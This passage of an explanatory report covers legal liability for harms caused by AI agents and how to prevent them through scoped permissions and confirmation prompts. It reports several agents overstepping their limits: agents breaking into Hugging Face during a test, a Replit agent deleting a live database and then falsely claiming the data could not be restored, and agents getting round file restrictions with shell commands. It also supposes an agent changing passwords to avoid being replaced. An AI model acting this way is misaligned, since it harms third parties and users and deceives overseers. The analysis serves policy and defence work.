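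The bill could do more for organisations that want to control agents on their own networks. Suppose a hospital finds that a supplier's scheduling agent is copying patient records. With an inventory and a working way to revoke access, the hospital could stop the agent in minutes and decide later whether the supplier was dishonest or careless, or whether the agent was pursuing a goal of its own. These measures would help with all three sources of harm. They would help less against an outside group such as GTG-1002, whose agents would not appear in the inventory until they had broken in.

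Another proposal, Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, might give honest operators a reason to identify their agents. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's article *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the act would let verified agents use major online platforms on behalf of consumers. Platforms would then find it easier to treat unverified agents with suspicion.

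Sources disagree about whether the Stop Rogue AI Act was formally introduced in September. Gottheimer's office announced its introduction on 9 September, but a week later WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) listed it among bills that lawmakers had announced but not yet introduced. Lawmakers do sometimes announce a bill before introducing it. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that Gottheimer announced another AI bill on 18 September and introduced it with Lawler on 10 November.

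The Stop Rogue AI Act was still a proposal on 18 November 2026, according to Crowell & Moring. If it doesn't become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to start again. Gottheimer's party will control both chambers in the new Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), which may help the bill get a hearing. It would still need the signature of President Trump. In September he argued that the government already had enough criminal and regulatory authority over AI companies, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*.

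## Who answers for a harm that nobody intended

When nobody intended a harm, there is usually no criminal to punish, but somebody still has to bear the cost. If a company's agent breaks into a stranger's server, the stranger pays for the repairs unless the law makes the developer, the operator or the user pay. Hacking law often can't make them pay, because it depends on what somebody meant to do. Negligence, product liability and several other legal routes don't require that anyone meant harm. The victim still has to prove their case, though, which is often harder when an agent pursued its own goal than when it made a mistake on an innocent task.

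### The state of mind in hacking law

The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which both prosecutors and victims can use. Under its text in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, nearly every offence requires a particular state of mind. Three of the offences concern damage to a computer:

- knowingly sending a program or command, and intentionally causing damage with it;
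- intentionally getting into a computer without authorisation, and recklessly causing damage;
- intentionally getting in without authorisation, and causing damage and loss.

The last offence requires no intention to cause damage, so a hacker who crashes a server by accident can still be guilty of it. But the hacker must have meant to get in. If a company's agent breaks into a server overnight while the staff believe it is doing something else, it is not obvious that the company meant to get in.

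A victim who sues faces the same problem. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the victim must prove that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation or beyond it, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. The CFAA also bars civil claims over the negligent design of software, so a victim whose complaint is that a developer built its agent carelessly has to use another law.

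A court could ask what the company's staff knew and wanted, or it could treat the agent's purpose as the company's. The choice would matter a great deal in the Hugging Face case, because no person is known to have wanted the attack, while many agents wrote that they had no permission to carry it out. No court appears to have made that choice. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, wrote that there was "little to no existing caselaw" on how to assign responsibility for AI agents.

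### Amazon's case against Perplexity

The Ninth Circuit was ruling on Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Comet has an optional agent, the Assistant, which a user can ask to find a product on Amazon. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the Assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of the store. Perplexity declined to label the Assistant's visits in a way that would have let Amazon block them.

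Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 and won a preliminary injunction in March 2026. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit lifted it, finding that Amazon was unlikely to win under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). The law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and the judges held that Perplexity's Assistant is "a tool, not a person". They concluded that the user, rather than Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers with the tool's help. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make it a crime for ordinary people to shop with an agent. They reached the same result under California's hacking law.

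The ruling does not settle who answers for an agent that breaks into a system by itself. The judges did not need to ask what Perplexity intended because they had decided that it had not accessed Amazon's computers. Their reasoning also relied on a user having sent the Assistant to Amazon, whereas nobody had sent OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face. If those agents were tools, OpenAI was their user, but that does not prove that OpenAI meant to enter Hugging Face's systems.

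The judges limited the ruling to the facts before them and left open whether Perplexity might be liable under other laws, as McCarthy notes in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026). Ropes & Gray thinks the result might be different if the developer's servers contacted a website directly, or if the agent acted with less direction from its user. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and published McCarthy's article on his blog, adds that a software company could become the legally relevant actor if it does enough to help its users. He calls that threshold "undefined and currently invisible".

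The case is ongoing. Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, but the court left it in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then amended its suit. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that a claim about Perplexity employees' own actions might be viable, according to Eslinger's *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (2026). By 1 December, the judge had cut parts of the suit but allowed the claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed, according to Eslinger's *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (2026).

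### Negligence

A victim suing for negligence has to show that the defendant was careless, but not that anybody meant harm. *Panel* (Keith, 2026), an account of a discussion among legal and technical experts in Washington, lists the usual requirements: a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, an injury that the law recognises, and a causal link between the failure and the injury.

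The American judge Learned Hand offered a formula in 1947 for deciding which precautions are reasonable. Omitting a precaution is negligent if it would have cost less than the expected loss it would have prevented:

B < (p₀ − p₁) × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, p₀ is the chance of the loss without it, p₁ is the chance with it, and L is the size of the loss.

Suppose an agent has a 5% chance each year of causing a $10 million loss, and a safeguard costing $200,000 a year would reduce that chance to 1%. The safeguard would cut the expected loss by 4% of $10 million, or $400,000 a year. That is twice what it costs, so omitting it is negligent.

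The formula suits faulty delegation fairly well. Many of the precautions are cheap and familiar, such as a limit on how many requests an agent may send to a website. That limit would have protected the company whose server slowed down under millions of price queries. The victim can point to the missing limit without explaining what happened inside the model. The hardest part may be deciding whose carelessness to blame if the user gave a vague instruction, the operator gave too much access and the developer trained the agent poorly.

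The formula works less well for an agent's own goals. If the agent can find a way round the same $200,000 safeguard, the safeguard might reduce the chance of a loss only from 5% to 4%. It would then prevent an expected loss of $100,000, so leaving it out would not be negligent, even though the agent is just as dangerous. The safeguard would be worth buying only if it reduced the chance by more than two percentage points. Nobody can measure the risk from an unfamiliar aim that precisely, so each side's expert could produce a number that favours their client.

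The harm must also be foreseeable, and a developer could argue that nobody expected an agent to form such an aim. Each published incident weakens this argument. After the Hugging Face break-in, a developer would struggle to persuade a court that it could not have foreseen its agents leaving a test and attacking an outside company.

### Product liability

A victim can also sue the maker of a defective product. Keith reports that such a claim could apply to an AI system if it counts as a product and either has a defect or comes with inadequate warnings. The victim must also show that the defect caused the injury.

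Courts have only begun to decide whether AI systems are products. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a 14-year-old boy who died after using a chatbot, a federal court in Florida let several claims about the chatbot's design proceed in 2025. It dismissed others and did not decide whether the company was liable, according to Mondaq.

When a user's vague instruction leads an agent to delete the wrong files, the developer can argue that the product worked and the user misused it. The victim can reply that an agent that deletes files without asking is badly designed. An agent's own goal looks more like a classic defect, because it comes from training that the developer controlled and the buyer could not inspect. It is also harder to prove, because the victim may need access to the model and its training data, which even METR did not have when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in.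 If courts also ask whether a safer design was available, the developer may be able to argue that nobody yet knows how to train the goal away.

The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill, would establish in law that AI systems are products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Josh Hawley's office. But the victim would still have to show fault. The bill's text, as quoted in Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), would make a developer liable for failing to take reasonable care, which is close to ordinary negligence. Reason opposes the bill, arguing that it would make companies spend time and money on excessive protections. Hawley and Richard Durbin introduced the bill on 30 September 2025. Like the Stop Rogue AI Act, it has a deadline of early January 2027.

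### An employer's liability for an agent

An employer usually has to pay for harm that an employee wrongfully causes while doing the job, even if the employer chose and supervised the employee carefully. The victim must prove that the employee did wrong and was acting as part of the job. The employer may escape liability if the employee had gone off on private business, which lawyers call a "frolic".

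Employers are generally liable for harm their employees cause while doing their jobs. If courts treated AI agents like employees, this rule would work well for faulty delegation and badly for agents' own goals. An agent that emails records to the wrong clinic is doing its assigned job badly, so the rule would apply. But if an agent changes its owner's passwords to avoid being replaced, it looks much more like an employee who has left the job to pursue their own ends, and employers generally aren't liable for that.

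The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, not as a legal agent. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) argues that this hurts companies, because an employer can escape liability when an employee goes on a "frolic", meaning they leave their work to pursue their own ends, and a tool can't do that. The rule may also hurt victims. An employer answers for an employee's wrong, but a tool can't commit one, so the victim may have to prove that the company itself was careless.

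In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada to what its website chatbot had told a customer, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own mistakes. The decision is not binding in the United States, and giving a customer wrong information is a much simpler matter than breaking into a stranger's server.

The law is more settled for contracts. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, a company's software can bind it to a deal that no one there has read. If a purchasing agent orders 10,000 chairs instead of 100, the company may well have to pay. Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act does not settle when an agent can legally bind its user, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

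### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

Under strict liability, the victim has to prove only that the defendant's activity caused the harm. The defendant has to pay even if they took every reasonable precaution.

In the negligence example, a 1% chance of a $10 million loss remains after the company buys the $200,000 safeguard. Under negligence, the victims bear that expected loss of $100,000 a year because the company has been careful, whereas under strict liability the company bears it. The company would still buy the safeguard under strict liability, because its expected costs would be $300,000 with it and $500,000 without it.

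Strict liability can also affect whether a company uses an agent. Suppose the agent earns $250,000 a year before these costs. Under negligence, the company buys the safeguard, keeps $50,000 and runs the agent, even though it causes an expected $100,000 of harm to others. Under strict liability, the company would expect to lose $50,000 a year, so it would not run the agent.

This approach works about equally well for harms from faulty delegation and from agents' own goals, because the victim does not need to explain why the agent acted. The main objection is that companies would have to pay for accidents they could not have prevented. That could discourage the use of agents whose benefits go mostly to other people, such as one that searches for new antibiotics.

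A company can be liable for more than it owns, so a law could also require it to hold insurance. Experts at Keith's panel discussed a model based on the Price-Anderson Act, which sets insurance and liability rules for the American nuclear power industry. An insurer has good reason to inspect a company's safeguards and can charge a careless company more.

Pricing the insurance would be difficult because the technology changes quickly and different companies' systems may have the same weaknesses. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $10 million loss. It expects ten claims a year, or $100 million. If the companies' accidents are unrelated, the total will usually be fairly close to that. But if all of them use one model and an update makes it behave dangerously, 1,000 claims could arrive together and cost $10 billion. Simultaneous claims are a particular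 worry with self-originated goals, because an aim that comes from training may be present in every copy of a model, while a customer's badly written instruction usually affects only that customer's agent.

### Whether autonomy leaves a gap in responsibility

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". It is fair to hold people responsible for a machine only if they can control it, and to control it they must be able to predict what it will do. Neither the maker nor the operator of a learning machine can fully predict its behaviour. Matthias concluded that for some harms, nobody can justly be blamed. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. In 2016 John Danaher described a related "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone for harm a robot caused but cannot find anyone who deserves it.

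Martin Hilbert, a communication professor at the University of California, Davis, disagrees that unpredictability leaves nobody responsible. The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI* describes his argument that a developer who can't predict each output may still be responsible for a known kind of failure. He traces every AI system through five layers of human choice:

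- the objective that the system should pursue;
- its training, including the choice of data and feedback;
- its deployment, including permissions and safeguards;
- the user's instructions;
- continuing care, such as monitoring and responding to problems.

Hilbert asks at each layer who made the decision, whether it caused foreseeable harm, and how much of the responsibility that person or company should bear. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI made the main decisions at every layer, from choosing the test to responding when an earlier run went wrong.

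Responsibility is much harder to divide when a different company controls each layer. Hilbert compares this with the Superfund hazardous-waste cleanup law, under which one polluter may have to pay the whole bill if nobody can separate its share from the others'. He also proposes that when a foreseeable harm occurs, the company have to show that it took adequate care. This would most help people harmed by an agent's self-originated goals, because the company usually holds nearly all the evidence about training.

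The Vanderbilt law professor Daniel Gervais and John Nay, a fellow at Stanford's Center for Legal Informatics, argue that the gap disappears if the law treats intent functionally. Courts have never been able to look into a defendant's mind, they point out. Judges infer intent from conduct, and attribute it to corporations, which have no minds. According to Mondaq, Gervais and Nay suggest five factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional:

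- how far the system went beyond what a person directed;
- whether it kept pursuing an objective despite obstacles;
- whether its designers meant people to trust it or become attached to it;
- how hard its behaviour is to explain;
- how risky the setting was, and how vulnerable the users were.

Responsibility would then fall on a person or company, without making the AI system a legal person. Gervais and Nay's approach could help supply the missing state of mind that hacking law requires. The agents that attacked Hugging Face went far beyond their instructions and kept going despite obstacles, so a court might treat the break-in as intentional. But the factors concern the agent's conduct more than any company's fault. A court would still need a reason to assign the intention to the developer rather than to the operator or user.

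Several participants in Keith's panel warned against assuming that a developer has criminal intent just because its agent broke the law. A criminal conviction generally requires proof of the defendant's own state of mind, though recklessness is enough for some offences. This is a good reason to treat compensation and punishment separately. Civil law commonly makes companies pay for damage they did not intend, but it would be much harder to justify imprisoning a company's chief executive because of a purpose that a court attributed to its software.

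Matthias's argument is more convincing about blame than about compensation, because a society can require a company to pay for harm its agents cause without believing that anyone there behaved badly.

### Dogs, foxes and wolves

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center compare AI systems with animals in medieval English law. They classify a system by the risk it poses and by whether anyone can be held accountable for it, according to Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*

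| | Someone is accountable | Nobody is clearly accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | Pomeranian: a city's chatbot that gives business advice | Fox: a free model that thousands of developers have copied and changed |
| Higher risk | Pit bull: a system that helps decide which emergency patients to treat first | Wolf: agents that earn money, write software and create more agents |

The owner of a Pomeranian or a pit bull pays for the damage it causes, and pit bulls also need closer regulation. The researchers recommend rules that keep wolves, the ownerless agents, away from anything dangerous. Weinstock also suggests that high-risk systems carry digital "dog tags" naming their owner and permissions. If nobody can trace an agent to a person, he would hold the agent itself liable, as the law does with a corporation. That would compensate a victim only if the agent had money, which may be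 why he also proposes insurance pools and government compensation funds.

Comparing agents to dogs avoids the question of what an agent wanted, because a dog's owner pays for a bite whether the dog was frightened or vicious. Harvard Magazine presents the Hugging Face break-in as a version of the wolf scenario, which seems wrong. OpenAI owned the agents and identified them within days, so the case was closer to a pit bull escaping from its yard.

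### California's AB 316 and the suits against OpenAI

California's AB 316, signed on 13 October 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the law, as published in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, someone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system can't defend a civil case by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law does not create strict liability, and defendants may still dispute whether they caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable and how much of the fault belongs to someone else.

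An early test may come from a lawsuit that the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) filed against OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST relies on California's hacking law, which covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone else to access it. LASST also cites AB 316 to stop OpenAI from blaming the agents. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

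AB 316 may help LASST less than it seems to. It removes a defense, but LASST must still prove that OpenAI acted "knowingly". LASST alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were running out of control (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). The alert of 27 June supports the claim that staff knew agents had misbehaved, but it does not show that anyone knew the agents would later enter Hugging Face.

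LASST says no AI agent has hacked it, as far as it knows. It is using a state unfair competition law to seek a court order against further intrusions. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, decided to sue after Hugging Face indicated that it would not take legal action and Nvidia agreed to buy the company, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). Civil liability usually depends on a victim wanting to sue, and a business may prefer to stay on good terms with a large AI company.

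State governments can sue when victims don't. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over inadequate safeguards, as Holtzclaw reported in *'Autonomous' Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (2026). Florida's attorney general had already sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Dickinson Wright, Florida wants to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards that an outside party has approved.

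### The AI Agent Accountability Act

On 1 October 2026 Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would extend the CFAA to the companies behind agents. Under the bill, as MeriTalk describes it, an operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that "recklessly causes" hacking damage or loss. A developer would be liable, under both criminal and civil law, for failing to put reasonable safeguards in place when it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack.

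It matters whose recklessness counts, because courts already know how to judge a user's recklessness but would have to decide what recklessness means for software. MeriTalk's summary attributes it to the agent. Before the announcement, however, Hawley described a version in which users would be liable when they deploy agents "in a reckless way", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*.

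A large developer would probably meet the knowledge test almost automatically, because it tests its models for hacking ability. OpenAI was running such a test when its agents attacked Hugging Face. The argument in court would then be about whether the safeguards were reasonable, and the negligence formula applies to that question. The knowledge test would suit both faulty delegation and self-originated goals, since the developer only needs to know what the agent can do, not what it will want to do. But the panel's warning about criminal intent applies strongly here, because "had reason to know" is a low standard for a criminal offence and Murphy has said that the heads of AI companies could face prison.

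RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) compares the plan to making a carmaker pay when robbers use its car to get away. This is a fair objection in cases of malicious use, although a developer that ignored an obvious danger might share the blame. The objection doesn't apply when nobody intended the harm. If a car drove itself into a bank, most people would want an explanation from the manufacturer.

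The bill was still a proposal on 9 November 2026, according to Dickinson Wright, and it has the same January deadline as the AI LEAD Act. Other proposals may compete with it. On 7 October, a House Democrat published a draft that would make it easier for victims to sue AI developers (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

### Contracts that move the cost to customers

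While legislators try to make AI companies liable, at least one large provider has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes, according to Dickinson Wright.

A contract generally binds only the people who agree to it. If a shop's agent crashes a hospital's website, the hospital can still sue the agent's provider because it never accepted the provider's terms. But if the hospital sues the shop, the shop may have to pay, and the terms it accepted may stop it from recovering any of the money from the provider, even if the fault was in the model.

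This arrangement makes some sense for faulty delegation, because the shop chooses the instructions and permissions, but little sense for harm from an agent's own goal, which the shop did not cause and usually could not detect. It also weakens the incentive to prevent such harm for the provider, the company best placed to change how the model is trained. A large customer may negotiate better terms, but a small shop probably can't.

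### When the firm is unknown, insolvent or abroad

All these routes except a compensation fund require a defendant. According to Dickinson Wright, independent researchers have attributed the May 2026 attack on RubyGems to OpenAI's agents, partly because some of the packages involved had "oai" in their names. OpenAI says it is investigating. Anyone can put "oai" in a package name, so a court would probably want stronger evidence.

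A company with little money has less to fear from a lawsuit. Suppose the company in the negligence example has only $1 million. It can't pay more than that, so the safeguard reduces its expected payment from $50,000 to $10,000. The safeguard costs $200,000 and saves the company only $40,000, so the company leaves it out. Compulsory insurance would restore the incentive if the insurer checked for the safeguard. Without insurance, the victim has to look for somebody else to pay. If a court finds a bankrupt operator 70% at fault for a $10 million loss and the developer 30%, and each owes only its own share, the victim gets $3 million. Under a rule like Superfund's, the developer might have to pay all $10 million.

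Collecting money from a foreign company may be harder than winning in court. An American judgment is of little use if the company has no property in the United States and its own country's courts won't enforce it. The AI LEAD Act would require foreign developers to register before offering their systems, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*. That might help against a company that wants American customers, but it would not cover a foreign operator that downloads a model, runs it on its own computers and never sells anything in the United States.

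A compensation fund could pay victims in all three situations, because they would not have to find or sue the company responsible. But if every AI company paid the same levy into the fund, careless companies would have no financial reason to improve.

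## Preventing harm from badly given instructions: permissions and confirmation prompts

Compensation doesn't restore a lost file, so it is usually better to stop a badly given task before it does damage. An operator or user can limit what the agent can do and require it to ask a person before certain actions. Limits work fairly well if the agent can't bypass them, but confirmation prompts work less well because people approve most of them with little attention.

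### How innocent tasks go wrong

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm by the agent, and the rest described possible attacks or flaws. People rarely write a report when nothing goes wrong, so the study shows how these failures happen but not how often.

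Many instructions leave out a limit that seemed obvious to the person giving them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work on a program. The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. In 50 of the 290 reports, the agent understood the task but went too far, for instance by deleting all of a project's code when the user had asked it to delete only the files it had created.

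An agent can also be wrong about its surroundings. It may think a database is a test copy when customers are using it, or that nobody else needs a file that a whole team shares.

Wide access makes such mistakes more damaging. One agent tried to delete a file named "~", which on many computers stands for the user's home folder, and deleted the home folder instead. The agent needed access to only one project but had access to all of the user's files.

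Agents also lose instructions during long runs. A model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, the software replaces the earlier part with a summary. This is called compaction, and the summary can leave out an instruction. Zhong and colleagues found 28 reports of instructions lost this way, and 38 of agents ignoring instructions they still had. A better model might ignore fewer instructions, but it would still lack any that the summary left out.

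### The Replit database and the Meta researcher's inbox

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with an agent from the company Replit. He had told it not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). The agent also had an instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing" (SFist, 2025), and Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes.

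But the agent still had access to the live database, which Replit had not properly separated from the development database. The agent deleted the live data on more than 1,200 executives and more than 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). It then wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data.

Most of this account comes from Lemkin's own posts and screenshots, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it "unacceptable". The agent's later statement that it had panicked is weak evidence of why it acted. In response to the incident, Replit began automatically separating development databases from live ones and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Lemkin's freeze had been only an instruction, and he complained that users had no way to enforce a freeze. He said the agent broke it again seconds after he posted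 this complaint.

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email. She asked it to look through her inbox and "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to", according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. The same setup had worked for weeks on a small practice inbox. The agent could delete messages, although the task only required reading them.

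The agent started deleting emails in bulk. Yue could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer and shut down all its processes. In her post, quoted by Fortune (2026), she described watching the agent "speedrun deleting your inbox".

Accounts of the damage differ. Windows Central and the OECD's AI-generated summary, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), report that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* entry reports only that it tried to delete emails. It probably deleted some, since IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes Yue telling the agent it had been deleting them without her approval.

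Yue thinks her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that her instruction was lost. This is plausible but not certain. She had earlier removed instructions telling the agent to be proactive, and said she might have missed one.

Both cases are faulty delegation, and in both the main safeguard was an instruction the agent was supposed to follow, like Alice's request in the class-booking example to be consulted. If Yue's email account had let the agent read messages but not delete them, she would have kept all her emails even if the agent forgot her instruction.

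### Limiting access to what the task needs

A scoped permission limits an agent to the data, actions, amounts and time that its task needs. Riedl and Desai note that a human agent has a legal duty of loyalty, so in theory nobody has to list everything the agent may not do. Software has no such duty, so somebody has to specify its limits.

Suppose a theatre cancels its Friday performance, and the manager tells an agent to refund 200 tickets that cost $75 each. The manager could set the permissions as follows:

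1. List what the task requires, which is seeing who booked, returning their money and telling them about it.
2. Limit the data to Friday's bookings, so that the agent can't see other performances or the staff payroll.
3. Limit the actions to refunding the original card and sending one approved email. The agent can't pay anyone new.
4. Limit the amounts to $75 a ticket and $15,000 in total.
5. End the access on Sunday night, whether or not the work is finished.
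6. If the agent passes the emails to a sub-agent (a second agent working under it), give the sub-agent the names, addresses and approved email, but no access to refunds. The manager can withdraw the access of either agent at any time, and the sub-agent's access ends when the main agent's does.

If the theatre has $400,000 in the bank and the agent has full access to the account, a misunderstanding could cost all of it. Under these limits the agent can pay out at most $15,000, which the theatre owes its customers anyway.

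Sub-agents need their own limits because they can't easily tell what the user wanted. Anthropic points out that a sub-agent receives the main agent's message as if it came from the user, so a task that nobody requested looks authorised. Claude Code's automatic checks therefore examine work when the main agent hands it over and again when the sub-agent returns it. In the theatre, a sub-agent with its own limits couldn't refund Saturday's audience even if it were wrongly told to.

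The booking and payment systems have to enforce these limits. If the manager only writes them into the agent's instructions, the agent can forget them, as OpenClaw may have forgotten Yue's.

### Measured effects of limits

Limits often fail because they cover one way of doing something and leave others open. In 77 of the reports Zhong and colleagues studied, the agent's software restricted its built-in file tools, but the agent could bypass the restriction by running an operating system command. Blocking particular commands does not work much better, because there are many ways to delete a file.

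When limits are too strict, people switch them off. One user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its protection against deletion so that the agent could remove some duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS to avoid both problems. It puts the limits in the filesystem, the part of a computer's software that stores and retrieves files, so a rule about a file applies whatever command the agent uses. If the agent tries to open a file that no rule covers, the user sees which file it is and can allow or refuse access, once or permanently. YoloFS also keeps the agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them, and the agent isn't permitted to accept them itself.

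The researchers tested it on 112 routine tasks, such as copying or deleting a file.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Times the user had to respond, per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex (OpenAI) | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot (GitHub) | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini (Google) | 75% | 2.2 |

Better limits halved the interruptions in Claude Code without reducing the number of tasks it completed. A badly chosen limit can lower an agent's score. Most of Gemini's failures came from a built-in rule against touching files outside the project.

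To measure harm, the researchers wrote 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly damaged files. On its own, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of them and asked the user first in the other. With YoloFS, no damage reached the real files in any task. In eight, the agent noticed the damage and reversed it. In the other three, it treated the changes as normal, so a user who accepted them without looking would have lost the files.

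These results come from the system's own designers, who used projects of only 10 to 41 lines of code. YoloFS protects only files, so it could not have stopped OpenClaw from deleting messages held by an email provider.

People may also be poor at writing their own limits. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, describe an experiment by a researcher named Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. The rules participants wrote in advance about acceptable consequences blocked fewer excessive actions than case-by-case approval or an AI reviewer did. Operators should therefore probably set sensible default limits and let users adjust them.

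Good defaults also matter because how much access people give agents seems to depend more on their habits than on the kind of work. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much independence they gave their agents, while differences between kinds of work, such as testing and security, explained 2.1%.

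### When to ask, and what to show

A confirmation prompt pauses the agent until a person approves or rejects an action. It is worth the interruption if a mistake would be serious and the person can spot it. Good candidates for a prompt are actions that are hard to reverse, spend more than a set amount, reveal private information, affect other people's property or go beyond the task.

The developers in Wu and colleagues' survey mostly agreed, with 65% wanting the agent to check with them before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code and 57% wanting it to ask when their instructions were ambiguous. But the most common reason for interrupting an agent, chosen by 65%, was that it had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Prompts that cover only dangerous commands therefore come too late to prevent the most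 common problem, whereas a question at the start might prevent it.

Many prompts tell the user too little. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), some products only ask "Allow this action?", and most show the raw command on a single line. Even a full command can be hard to judge. When a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file, the prompt showed a chain of commands and included an option not to be asked again about one of them. Choosing that option would have let the agent edit any file in the same way. A short command to run a setup script can also look harmless even if the script does something else.

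A useful confirmation prompt shows what will change, how much of it, whether the person can reverse it and how it relates to the request. Before OpenClaw began deleting Yue's emails, for example, a prompt could have shown her that the agent was about to remove 300 of them, that she had asked only for suggestions, and whether she could get the emails back.

Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, recommend that prompts distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach. Otherwise, if a user refuses to let an agent delete a folder, the agent may try to delete the files in it one by one. They also warn against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, because the user may just be tired of being asked.

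### Why people approve without reading

Users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article reported 93%. A high approval rate does not by itself prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of actions if only 5 in 1,000 were harmful.

Stronger evidence comes from an experiment that Anthropic commissioned with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session but fell to about 5% among testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

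The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user, but they knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful. Although the exact rate outside the experiment is uncertain, the decline over a session is consistent with people no longer reading requests after a long run of harmless ones.

In Wu and colleagues' survey, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was almost as high, at 61%, among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. A developer can read every line of a program and never notice that the agent opened a file of passwords while writing it, because that leaves no trace in the code.

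Warnings about incidents may not help much. Of the developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. Heavy users may both hear about more incidents and face more prompts, though the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Knowing about incidents probably doesn't make people careless. The figures are self-reported, and the sample does not represent all developers.

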